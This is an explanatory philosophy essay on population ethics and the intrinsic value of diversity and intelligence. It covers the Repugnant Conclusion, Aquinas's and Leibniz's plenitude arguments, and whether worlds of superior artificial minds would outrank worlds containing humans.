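# Is a world with more intelligence and more diversity a better one, and when would humans count as degenerate?

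## The question and the terms it needs

Some philosophers and technologists hold that the best future contains as much intelligent life, in as many forms, as possible. This view draws on population ethics, which deals with how many lives there should be and how well they should go, and on the older idea that a world with many kinds of things is richer than a uniform one. If intelligent minds are what make a world good, then minds better than human ones might have a stronger claim to the space and resources that humans use. Humans might also weaken their own claim by becoming degenerate, which means declining from an earlier or proper state rather than falling behind something else.

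Most of the dispute, but not all of it, is about axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. People on both sides tend to shift between the axiological questions and the rest.

### Four comparisons

"More intelligence and more diversity" covers at least three comparisons: more minds against fewer, more intelligent minds against less intelligent ones, and more kinds of mind against fewer. The worry about humans adds a fourth comparison, between a world with humans and one without them.

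One imaginary world, Reserve, holds 40 humans, 40 elephants, 40 crows and 40 octopuses. Another, Server, holds no humans, only 900 copies of one artificial mind that is better than any human at every task. Server has more minds, and they are more intelligent, but Reserve has more kinds of mind and includes humans. Someone who calls Server the better world because it contains "more intelligence" has already decided that the number and intelligence of its minds outweigh Reserve's diversity and the presence of humans there.

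Smaller changes to these worlds separate the terms further. If 40 parrots replace the 40 humans in Reserve, the number of minds and the number of kinds stay the same, but the humans are gone. If a thousand mice are added to Server, it has more minds and one more kind, but its average intelligence drops and its highest intelligence stays the same. "More intelligent" could therefore refer to the average, the total or the peak. None of this settles how well any of these lives go, and the 900 copies could be miserable.

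The comparison about humans depends on what "human" means. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humans die out by some future date. He counts the good and bad in every life that matters morally, not only in human lives. He then imagines a future with no human bodies and billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from scans of human brains and still psychologically much like people. Many would hesitate to call that extinction. If the point of survival is to conserve something valuable that already exists, it seems natural to count only descendants who resemble present people. If the point is for good values to shape the future, descendants could become radically alien and still count, provided they changed for the right reasons. For dates in the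 near future, the choice between these views hardly matters, because humanity and the species *Homo sapiens* would end together.

### Better outcomes and permitted acts

Whether one world is better than another is a separate question from whether anyone may bring about the better one. Consequentialists connect the two by holding that people ought always to do whatever would have the best results. Most of their critics agree that results matter but think other things matter too.

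The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) sets out the standard difficulty with two cases. In the first, a person can save two people from death only by committing a murder. A consequentialist can still forbid the murder by counting it as at least twice as bad as an ordinary death. In the second, the murder would prevent two other murders. Counting murder as worse no longer helps, because two murders are still worse than one. Most people think the murder would still be wrong, though they may accept it if it would prevent thousands. Philosophers call this sort of limit a constraint. Some theorists try to absorb constraints into axiology by ranking outcomes separately for each person, so that a world in which Franz murders is worse relative to Franz than one in which Jens does. Philosophers dispute whether value can be relative to a person.

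Greaves argues in *Population axiology* (2017) that any plausible ethical theory includes some ranking of outcomes, and that non-consequentialist theories limit that ranking's authority with constraints or with prerogatives, which are permissions to do less than the best. For example, even if a happy child makes the world better, it need not follow that anyone has a duty to have one.

The claim that a world of other minds would be better than a human one is separate from the claim that someone may end humanity to get it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. A person can also think that humanity could dwindle without anyone doing wrong, even if the result is a worse world.

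### Value in itself and value as a means

Money has instrumental value, meaning that it is good because of what it leads to. Much of what it buys is also good only for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually this chain of reasons has to end with something that is just good. That thing has intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself.

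Intelligence and diversity both have obvious instrumental value. Clever people invent medicines, and a varied set of tools gets complex jobs done. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) uses the tools example to contrast instrumental with intrinsic value. It is harder to say whether a world would be better for containing more intelligence or diversity if nothing further came of it. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing such questions by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He later compared a world containing only pleasure with one that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and he thought it absurd to prefer the first. A hedonist has to prefer the first, because hedonists hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good.

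Intrinsic value also differs from welfare, which is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but one can still deny that it makes the world better, and some would say it makes the world worse.

### Intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) evaluates six candidates, including IQ scores, adaptation to an environment and efficiency in learning. This report needs only two working senses of the term.

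One meaning of intelligence is skill at prediction. *P* (Gamez, 2025) proposes a single scale for measuring humans, animals and machines, and treats prediction as the most important component of intelligence. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, adjusted for the complexity of the predictions and the environment. Gamez tried it on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that forecast a series of data. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defines intelligence slightly more broadly, as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025).

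The other sense is success in reaching goals across many settings. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at it in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) by looking for what many earlier definitions had in common. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it mathematically. In outline, an agent's intelligence is the sum of the rewards it would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, with each reward weighted according to the environment's complexity. The definition is exact, but nobody can calculate the full sum because no program can compute the measure of complexity it uses.

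The two senses overlap a good deal, because an agent that cannot foresee the effects of its actions is acting more or less at random and will seldom reach its goals. But they are not the same, since a perfect forecaster who never acted would achieve nothing. Chen proposes defining intelligence as both the ability to predict accurately and the ability to benefit from the predictions.

Neither definition mentions consciousness. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and understanding matter to their measure only to the extent that they measurably affect performance. An absurdly large table of stored answers would score as well as a thinking being if it performed as well. They add that they are not denying that consciousness exists. A world could therefore rank very high on intelligence, in either sense, even if nobody in it felt anything.

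### Diversity

Stirling (2007) gives the most useful general definition of diversity in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*. He looked for what ecologists, economists and energy planners share when they use the word, and found three properties, each necessary but not sufficient on its own.

The diversity of a group of animals depends on its variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of kinds, so thirty mice have a variety of one, and a mixture of mice, opossums and frogs has a variety of three. Balance is how evenly the animals are spread over the kinds. Ten mice, ten opossums and ten frogs are better balanced than twenty-eight mice, one opossum and one frog. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Ten mice, ten rats and ten squirrels have the same variety and balance as ten mice, ten opossums and ten frogs, but they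 are less diverse because they are all rodents. Baum and Owe make the same point about conservation. They say that, other things equal, it is better to save a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals.

Variety is a count of kinds, balance depends on the fraction of the total that each kind makes up, and disparity depends on the distances between kinds. One common index, the Simpson index, adds up the squares of the fractions. This gives the chance that two random draws, putting the first animal back, yield the same kind. The index is about 0.33 for the even mixture of mice, opossums and frogs, and about 0.87 for the lopsided one. It would also be 0.33 for the three rodents, since it ignores disparity. Stirling doubts that any single formula could combine all three properties in a uniquely robust way. How to weigh balance against disparity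 is a matter of judgement. For example, an energy supply that draws 90 per cent from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three similar ones.

Even counting kinds requires deciding first which differences matter. Someone who treats rats and mice as a single kind will report less variety among the same thirty animals. The problem is sharper with minds. If each of the 900 copies in Server differed from the rest by one trivial preference, we could call them 900 kinds, but that high count would mean very little. Diversity is also a property of groups, so a frog on its own has none, as Baum and Owe observe, unless one counts the microbes in its gut.

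### Ways to rank populations

Whether more minds make a better world depends on how we compare populations of different sizes. In *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) illustrate this with two worlds, one with 100 people at a welfare of 10 each and the other with 200 people at a welfare of 5 each.

On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare. Both worlds contain 1,000 units, so they are equally good. (Taken far enough, the same arithmetic leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of lives barely worth living would beat any smaller and happier one.)

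On the average view, the better outcome is the one with higher welfare per person, so the world of 100 people is better, with an average of 10 compared with 5 in the other world.

On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed threshold, and a life below the threshold makes the world worse. With a threshold of 3, the 100 people contribute 7 each, or 700 in total, and the 200 contribute 2 each, or 400.

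On a prioritarian view, a gain in welfare matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. One of many ways to formalize this is to add up the square roots of each person's welfare. By that measure, the 200 people have the higher total, about 447 to 316.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone, so the comparison depends partly on who exists in each world. If the 100 people exist in both worlds and their welfare drops from 10 to 5 in the larger one, the larger world is worse for them, and on the usual versions of the view, adding happy people does not make up for that loss. If the two worlds have no one in common, neither is better for anyone.

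Perfectionism holds that developing certain capacities, such as reason, is good in itself, whatever pleasure it brings. A perfectionist would want to know what the 100 and the 200 do with their lives before ranking them.

Only the perfectionist values intelligence directly. The others, as stated here, compare worlds by welfare, so intelligence and diversity count when they make lives go better. Greaves notes that this is a simplification. Values such as desert or shared culture might matter independently of welfare, and population axiologists usually hold them fixed to study one thing at a time.

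### Moral status and speciesism

All of these views depend on which beings count morally. A being has moral status if its interests or rights count for its own sake. Mogensen reports that many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough even without such feelings, and others think having preferences is enough even without consciousness. A minority extend moral status to organisms with no mental life at all, including plants. So if the 900 copies in Server are brilliant but feel nothing and want nothing, none of them has moral status on most of these accounts.

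People also disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Suppose that a mouse and a man suffer pains of the same intensity and length. One popular view is that the pains matter equally. Many others hold that the man's pain matters more because he has a higher moral status. There might also be stronger constraints against harming beings of higher status for the sake of a greater good.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Peter Singer, who made the word famous, likened speciesism to racism. People usually use the word as an accusation, though some philosophers accept the label and defend the preference. A person can believe that some beings have higher moral status than others without being speciesist. For example, they might rank humans above mice because humans can reason and plan. They would then have to give the same status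 to any other creature or machine with those abilities, and perhaps a higher status to one that had them to a greater degree. Ranking humans first because they are human avoids that result, but requires an explanation of why species matters.

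## One of each or three of a kind: whether variety is good in itself

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that a universe with angels and other things in it is better than a universe of angels alone, because two natures are better than one. He agreed that an angel is better than a stone, but denied that two angels are therefore better than an angel and a stone. Lovejoy (1936) quotes the passage in *The Great Chain of Being*, a history of the belief that creation contains every possible kind of thing.

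Aquinas thought of angels as minds much better than ours, and he ranked the human soul lowest among intellectual beings. His comparison is therefore close to the one between Reserve, which has four kinds of mind, and Server, which has copies of a single better one.

Simple addition cannot give his answer. If an angel is worth 10 and a stone is worth 1, two angels are worth 20, and an angel and a stone are worth 11. The mixed pair is better only if the second angel adds less value than the stone does, or if the pair has value beyond that of its members. Baum and Owe note that the same intuition has prompted work on theories in which each further member of a species generally adds less value than the one before.

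Aquinas's own reasons were theological. He thought that creatures can resemble God but that no single species can do so well, because what is one and simple in God is spread over many kinds of creature. A God who made only one kind of thing would have left much of his power unused. Aquinas also held that the good of a species outranks the good of an individual, so a new species adds more to the universe than another member of an existing one.

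Leibniz took up the idea in his *Theodicy* of 1710, in reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, who had argued that a God who loved virtue would have made a world without vice. Leibniz answered that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, and that multiplying one thing, however noble, would be a kind of poverty. He thought it would be unreasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, or to smash all the porcelain in the house to drink only from gold cups. He was sure that God cares more about a man than about a lion, but not sure that God would prefer one man to the entire species of lions. Lovejoy infers from this argument that one copy of Virgil and one of the worst epic ever written are better than two copies of Virgil.

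These examples don't show that variety is good in itself, because each of them involves somebody who uses the things. A second copy of Virgil gives a reader nothing new. Leibniz added that sweet foods become insipid if we eat nothing else, which is true, but it only shows that variety is useful to creatures who get bored.

### The principle of plenitude

Both men were working with what Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude. In its narrow sense, the principle is that every kind of thing that could exist does exist. Lovejoy also used the name for several corollaries, including the claim that the world is better the more things it contains.

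He traces it to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which the main speaker explains why a changing world exists in addition to the eternal Ideas it is modeled on. The maker of the world was good, and a good being envies nothing, so he did not begrudge existence to anything that could have it. After making the immortals, he saw that the world would be incomplete without mortals, so he told the lesser gods to make them.

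The principle rests on the unusual assumption that God's goodness consists in giving existence as widely as possible, not just to the most excellent things. As Lovejoy puts it, whether a thing's existence is desirable has nothing to do with how excellent the thing is. Eighteenth-century writers used this idea to explain why the world contains so much that is bad. In their view, fools and criminals had places to fill, as angels did. The English politician Bolingbroke argued that if people always followed the moral law, they would not be human, and there would be a gap in the order of intelligent creatures.

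The assumption also left God with no choice, because a good God who must create everything possible could not have made any other world. Aquinas avoided this conclusion. He wrote that God makes many kinds of things, although his premises implied that God makes all possible kinds, and he said elsewhere that God could have made a better universe by adding to this one. Lovejoy finds this position plainly inconsistent.

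Lovejoy thinks the principle failed as an account of the world. A world that changes is never full, because at any one time it lacks some kinds of thing that it has at another. There are also infinitely many possible kinds, and a God who makes all of them has no way of selecting among them. Lovejoy concludes that the world contains the kinds it just happens to contain. He still considers the intrinsic worth of diversity one of the great discoveries of the human mind, though he warns that a person who says yes to everything has no character.

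But Plato, Aquinas and Leibniz thought another kind of thing was worth having because God had wanted it. Anyone who rejects that reason and still prefers the angel and the stone needs a different one.

### Three objects in a capsule

Baum and Owe look for that support in a version of Moore's isolation test. In it, the universe is about to turn to dust and then to nothing, but humanity can first launch one capsule that will survive. Nobody will ever open it. The capsule holds three objects, and the only ones available are cups, balls and shoes. Should humanity send one of each or three of a kind?

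They would send one of each, because they think each additional cup adds less value than the one before. This can't be because a mixed set is more useful or enjoyable, since nobody will be there to use it or look at it. But the three objects would be the last relics of human civilization, and people might want them to be representative. That would give the mixed set historical value, which is not intrinsic. One of Napoleon's hats, for example, sold for $1.4 million only because he had worn it.

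So Baum and Owe replace the household goods with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. These objects have never existed before, can exist only inside the capsule, and are known only to differ from one another. Baum and Owe would still send one of each. They then suppose that a random process fills the capsule, in case the value came from humanity's act of choosing, and they would still hope for one of each. They confidently conclude that diversity is good in itself in at least some cases, and they do not think their intuitions are unusual.

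Using invented objects removes the historical explanation, but someone who knows nothing about the three objects may still want one of each as a hedge. If blarghs turn out to be hideous, a capsule with three of them is worse than a capsule with one. The expected value is the same for any mixture, but a cautious person will hope the random process produces one of each, even if variety is worth nothing. To rule out hedging, we would have to stipulate that a blargh, a criftula and a dombit are equally good. One of each may still seem slightly better then, but it is harder to be confident that it is.

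Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, would reject the case on other grounds. He thinks that worlds matter morally only through the experiences of those who live in them. Moore described two worlds, one exceedingly beautiful and one as ugly as possible, with nobody in either, and held that we have reason to prefer the beautiful one. Livermore sees no moral difference between them. Presumably, a capsule of lifeless objects would matter no more to him, however varied they are. He values variety only in experiences, and he thinks this limit keeps moral concern from extending to every diverse set of things, even the treats in a candy shop. On his view, adding Aquinas's stone to the angel would have no moral value, though adding a frog probably would.

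The two sides disagree less when the capsule has passengers. Baum and Owe would choose three different organisms over three similar ones, and a more diverse group of people over a less diverse one, provided everyone in the capsule would live equally well either way. Patrick Shin had objected that it is absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of bank robbers. Baum and Owe answer that a racially mixed gang would be better if bank robbers were the only people who could survive the end of the universe. Livermore could agree with them, as long as the robbers had different experiences.

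### How much variety is enough

A preference for one of each among the capsule's three objects might not extend to something as large as a galaxy. To consider variety on a larger scale, Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else about them, and they ask whether it is good to put things in it. The box can hold anything from the human population to the Milky Way. Using it takes no effort, and the added diversity has no side effects.

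Baum and Owe are torn over how much diversity is best. If diversity is good, more of it should be better. But the best amount may lie somewhere in the middle, as it does in a painting, which can be too plain or too messy. They lean towards more, for three reasons. Too much diversity does practical harm in real ecosystems and societies, and people may expect the same in the box, where it doesn't apply. The preference for a middle amount may be a matter of aesthetic taste. And very diverse systems are so complex that human minds may fail to grasp them. But Baum and Owe call the question difficult and say that their intuitions don't settle it.

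The box also shows how much depends on the definition of diversity. Suppose it gives everyone a common language, so that society keeps working, and a second language. The second languages could be different for each person and all unrelated. They could instead form a large family of related languages, or some could be common and others rare. Each result would be the most diverse on some definition.

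Baum and Owe themselves prefer variety in the overall pattern as well as in the individual items. With three objects, they want three kinds. With 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds, so that some kinds have more members than others. For example, 86 kinds could have one member each, and four more could have two, three, four and five. Having 100 kinds would make the pattern uniform, because every kind would have exactly one member. They do not claim to have worked out the range precisely. Their preference departs from Stirling's definition, on which an even spread makes a group more diverse.

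This preference looks much like aesthetic taste too. Baum and Owe discount the happy medium because it may come from a sense of beauty, but so could their fondness for complex patterns and the liking for variety in general. The clearest statement they found of why social diversity is good in itself comes from Sienho Yee, who calls it beautiful and glorious and adds that "we just like it". The philosopher George Sher dismisses such claims as personal taste. Baum and Owe reply that one could say the same about any claim of intrinsic value, and that moral philosophy would lose a great deal if it gave up intuitions. That is fair, but it leaves open whether this intuition is a moral one. The capsule removes usefulness completely but beauty only in part. Nobody will see the objects, but the person considering the case may still find the thought of a varied set more pleasing.

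### What variety is worth beside other things

In the third thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange all the matter in the cosmos, within the laws of physics, into whatever arrangement is morally best. Suppose that welfare is good, and that one small arrangement of atoms produces more of it than any other. The genie might then get the most welfare by repeating that arrangement everywhere, since any variation would lower the total.

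Baum and Owe both think diversity should not count for much when other values are at stake, but they disagree about what to ask the genie for. One would ask it to maximize welfare, or whatever else is good, and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up a little of those other goods for diversity.

If the best tile is not a human life, someone who uses diversity only as a tie-breaker would keep no humans, because replacing the last one with another tile would still raise the total value a little. Someone who gives diversity even a small weight might keep some humans, since the first few members of a kind add the most diversity and would use almost none of the universe's resources. The same reasoning would keep a few members of any other kind that needs as few resources.

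Livermore also allows that variety can outweigh some loss of total welfare or fairness. In his main example, an advanced society sends out ships carrying frozen embryos, and each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people in orbit around a distant star. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries genetic copies of the same million founders. Under the Unique Plan, every ship has different founders, but this is harder to do, so the society sends fewer ships.

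One ordinary reason to favour the Unique Plan is that a varied set of colonies might be more likely to survive unforeseen dangers. Another is that colonists might find their projects less worthwhile if they knew that near-copies of themselves were pursuing the same ones. Livermore sets both reasons aside by assuming that the Identical Plan produces more colonies even after allowing for risk, that its colonists do not mind being copies, and that it yields higher total welfare. He still sees a reason to favour the Unique Plan, because its people will live a wider range of lives. He compares this to caring about equality, except that his concern is how welfare is spread over kinds of experience rather than over people.

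Livermore notes that his view could give reasons to favour synthetic life or artificial intelligence, presumably because new kinds of mind could have new kinds of experience. That is a reason to add such minds alongside humans. Replacing humans would add the new experiences but lose the human ones.

### More sickness, more poverty, more pain

Adding variety can also mean adding things that nobody wants. Mathieu Bouville pointed out that we could make a mostly clever and healthy population more diverse by having more people who are stupid or sick. Sahotra Sarkar similarly noted that a rich population becomes more diverse if some of its members are poor. In a wider discussion of how biologists measure diversity, Sarkar (2010), in *Diversity*, argues that anyone who calls diversity desirable is relying on ethical or aesthetic assumptions and should make them explicit.

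Baum and Owe reply that wealth is good mainly for what it buys. They imagine one policy that produces two rich families and another that produces a rich family and a poor one, with all four families equally happy. It is then no longer obvious that the first policy is better. They also distinguish types from amounts. People who value biodiversity want different types of creature, but they don't think an ecosystem of 2,000 animals beside one of 1,000 is better than two of 2,000 because the numbers vary. Similarly, someone can welcome different types of intelligence, such as numeracy and creativity, without welcoming different amounts of it.

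The distinction helps, but Baum and Owe cannot easily rely on it. They admit that it is not always clear (carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are different types of molecule because they have different amounts of oxygen). They also give some value to differences in amount when they choose 80 or 90 kinds over 100. An easier reply is that variety has some value, but sickness and poverty do far more harm than the added variety does good. They reply this way to another of Bouville's examples. Women are underrepresented in prison, so a government could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women. Baum and Owe accept that other considerations can outweigh diversity there, but deny that this makes diversity worthless.

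Baum and Owe have more trouble with a case in which every option is bad. The capsule must carry three people, all in pain so severe that a life containing nothing else would not be worth living. Should they suffer three different kinds of pain or the same kind? Baum and Owe tentatively choose the same kind, perhaps because it is bad for a type of pain to exist at all.

If variety were good no matter what varied, three kinds of pain would be slightly better than one. Aquinas came close to this view when he wrote that a universe without evil would not be as good as the actual one. Baum and Owe's answer suggests instead that variety magnifies the value of what varies, making good things better and bad things worse. But then variety should make no difference among neutral things, and a cup that nobody will ever use seems neutral. Baum and Owe could say that variety is good except among bad things,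 but they would need to explain the exception. Anyone who builds a formal theory that rewards variety, such as the Saturation View discussed below, has to decide how it will treat different kinds of suffering.

### Lost unity and lost species

Katie McShane imagines a world with so many kinds of things, all so different from one another, that nature has little unity or cohesion left. Baum and Owe agree that nobody should keep adding species to an ecosystem, but they think the obvious reason is practical, because at some point the ecosystem would stop working well. On this reading, something like the flourishing of the ecosystem is good in itself, and both variety and unity can serve or harm it.

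This reply assumes that unity is valuable only as a means, which some philosophers deny. Livermore mentions Peter Miller, who explained the value of natural systems by their richness, a quality that includes both variety and unity. Aquinas thought that the perfection of the universe lay in its orderly variety, and that improving one creature alone could spoil the proportions of the whole. If unity is good in itself, McShane's world has lost something that matters. Its variety could still be good, just as a sad but accurate belief can be good because it is accurate.

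Elliott Sober objected that the value of variety can't fully explain why many environmentalists care a great deal about every extinction, since losing one species out of millions reduces variety very little. Neil Levy extended the point to cultures. He imagined a machine that painlessly turns the willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority, which leaves them better off but ends their culture. Most people would regret the loss even if the world had plenty of cultures left. Baum and Owe accept all of this and take it to show that people also value species and cultures for reasons other than variety. They never claimed that variety was the only thing of value.

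The reply is sound, but it limits how far the value of variety can justify preserving humanity. Losing humans would remove a quarter of the kinds of mind in a world with four kinds, but only a millionth in a world with a million. The loss would be larger if humans were very unlike the rest, but a future rich in different minds would probably include some that resembled us. So the more new kinds of mind people create, the less variety depends on keeping humans. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be a terrible loss even in such a world must value humans for something besides the variety they add.

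## Parfit's enormous population: whether more minds make a better world

A world might be better just because it has more minds, whether or not they add variety. On the total view, adding minds makes a world better whenever their lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything. The British philosopher Derek Parfit worked out the implications of this idea.

One imaginary world has 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 80, and another has 10 trillion people who each have a welfare of 0.1. Zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so people in the first world have wonderful lives and people in the second have lives barely worth living. Welfare adds up to 800 billion in the first world and 1 trillion in the second, so the second is better on the total view.

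The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population with superb lives, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagined these barely worthwhile lives as painless but drab, with little to enjoy except muzak and potatoes. He compared the larger population to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together might hold more than any given number of full bottles. Most people think the world with the larger population would be much worse.

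In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) replaced the people in this population with much simpler beings, such as early sentient animals with pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun. He did this because some people might make something of a life of muzak and potatoes, for example by composing long poems in their heads, while others might find it unbearable. By the same reasoning, enough of these animals would be better than billions of humans living the best possible human lives. This version matters more to someone who wants as many minds as possible, because lizards have minds too.

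Parfit did not think it helped the total view that nobody could actually create such a population. Suppose someone believes that only the relief of suffering matters. This belief implies that it would be best if all life on Earth ended painlessly, and the believer can't defend it by pointing out that nobody is able to bring this about.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Rejecting the total view does not solve the problem, because Parfit reached the same conclusion by a different argument. That argument introduces another world, usually called A+, between the small happy world (A) and the enormous drab one (Z).

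| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 80, and 9.99 trillion others at 0.01 | 899.9 billion | about 0.09 |
| Z | The same 10 trillion people as in A+, all at 0.1 | 1 trillion | 0.1 |

*Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel, 2015) gives the standard names for the premises. The Mere Addition Principle holds that if we add people with lives worth living and affect nobody else, the result is at least as good as before, so A+ is at least as good as A. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, so Z is better than A+. Together with transitivity, these premises imply that Z is better than A.

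None of the premises is easy to reject. In Parfit's original version, the extra people live in the Americas before anyone has crossed the Atlantic, so the two groups don't know about each other and the inequality between them is nobody's fault. Anyone who thinks A+ is worse than A has to say it would have been better if the people across the ocean had never lived, though their lives are worth living and they harm no one. Anyone who denies that Z is better than A+ seems to be saying the best-off people matter most, a view Parfit called Elitism. Someone who rejected Transitivity and preferred A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z would pay a little for each exchange and end up back at A with less money.

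Huemer (2008) accepts the conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* and uses a stronger argument for it, which also appears in Parfit's 1986 essay. Here the original people gain when the others join them. If their welfare in A+ is 81 instead of 80, the total is 909.9 billion, still less than Z's. Everyone who would exist in either world now has a selfish reason to prefer A+ to A. The new premise, that such a change makes the world better, is what Huemer calls the Benign Addition Principle, and it is much harder to deny than mere addition.

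### Three ways out

The average view ranks A first, since A's average is 80 and Z's is 0.1. It also ranks A+ far below A, so it rejects both kinds of addition. But it rejects additions that seem plainly good. Parfit noted that, on this view, it might be best if only the best-off nation, say the Norwegians, had children from now on. The view can even count added misery as an improvement. *Population Ethics* points out that if the only person in existence is in agony, creating a million people in very slightly milder agony would raise the average. Few moral philosophers accept the view.

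With a threshold of 1, a critical-level view scores A at 790 billion and Z at minus 9 trillion. On this view, every life in Z makes the world worse, though each is worth living. Suppose A's people already exist and someone must add either 10 trillion lives at 0.1 or a billion lives of torment at minus 100. Adding the drab lives lowers the total by 9 trillion, while adding the tormented lives lowers it by only 101 billion, so the view ranks adding the tormented lives as better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair, because people who hold the view would regret the tormented lives too, but he couldn't see how the view could be true. A lower threshold makes the problem less severe, but it also brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough lives just above the threshold still outrank any number of superb ones.

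Some theorists replace the threshold with a range, say from 0 to 5. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as it was. Z is then neither better nor worse than A, but people who find Z repugnant usually want to say it is worse. Nebel agrees with the philosopher John Broome that the range is also ad hoc. Two careers can be hard to rank because each is better in some way, but adding a good life does not seem to make the world worse in any way, so it's unclear why the two worlds should be hard to compare.

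Person-affecting views at first avoid the conclusion that Z is better than A, because nobody in A is worse off for the absence of trillions of other people. But they have trouble with Benign Addition. A+ is better than A for the original 10 billion, who gain one unit each. Z has the same people as A+, and the many gain about 899 billion units while the few lose 809 billion, so Z is better than A+ on an ordinary weighing of gains and losses. But Z is far worse than A for the original 10 billion, so a view that gives no weight to the benefit of coming into existence must rank A above Z. The rankings form a circle, which violates Transitivity.

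Many defenders of person-affecting views add that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. The simplest form of this claim implies that an empty world would be better than one where almost everyone flourishes but a few people have a disease that makes their lives not worth living.

### Mozart, muzak and potatoes

Parfit wanted to rank A above Z without Elitism. In 1986 he suggested that the best things in life have a kind of value that no number of lesser things can match, a view he called perfectionism.

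Parfit first compared two futures for a single person. One is another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he named the Century of Ecstasy. The other is an endless life of muzak and potatoes, which he named the Drab Eternity. Every drab day has a little value, so if we add up the days, the eternity eventually has more total value than the century. Parfit still thought the century would give him the better future. Perfectionism applies this judgement to whole worlds, so no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for losing the best art, creative work and relationships.

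To see how this blocks the argument, imagine going from A to Z in many small stages. At an early stage the world loses Mozart's music, then Haydn's, and then Venice. A perfectionist can say that losing Mozart is a change for the worse even though it brings people a large net benefit. The objection has to come early, because near Z the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and it would be absurd to deny great benefits to the worst-off people in order to keep it.

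Z repelled Parfit partly because the best experiences had vanished from it. If everyone in Z had one of the best experiences once, and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time, he would still find it hard to call Z better than A, but he would find that conclusion less repugnant. Elitism could not explain the difference, because the people in Z are just as badly off either way.

But quality declines gradually from the best things to the rest. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, some other composer is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It seems odd that no amount of one thing could be as valuable as something only slightly better. Parfit admitted that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

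By 2016 Parfit had a reply, based on the idea that very different things are often only roughly comparable. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer. It might also be neither better nor worse than being a slightly more successful writer, although the second writing career is clearly better than the first. So a series of steps can end somewhere worse even if no single step is a change for the better or worse. Parfit could then say that no small step from A towards Z is an improvement and that Z is much worse than A. He conceded that this was not plausible for some of the steps taken alone, but defended it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view still implies something almost identical to the Repugnant Conclusion.

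Perfectionism also protects humans less than it first seems to. It ranks the people in A above any number of lizards because of what people can do and lizards can't. If some other mind could do things as far above Mozart as Mozart is above muzak, the same reasoning would rank a world of such minds above any number of humans. Perfectionists could reply that Mozart already belongs in the highest category, but they would then have to explain why the scale stops about where human abilities do.

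### Lives that count for less as numbers grow

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, began from a different thought, that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Views of this type are called variable-value views. A simple one scores a world as follows, where n is the number of people who ever live:

value = average welfare × n/(1 + n/10^10)

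The multiplier here is close to n in a small population, is half of n at 10 billion people, and never exceeds 10 billion, whereas the total view multiplies the average by n. A scores 80 × 5 billion, or 4 × 10^11. Z scores just under 10^9, and adding more people at 0.1 cannot raise its score above that limit.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, credit the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the first fully specified version of the variable-value view. They note that the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the multiplier has an upper limit. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, argued that it meets all of Parfit's requirements for a good theory except the Mere Addition Principle, which it breaks in the less compelling cases. Ng preferred to keep the total view and accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

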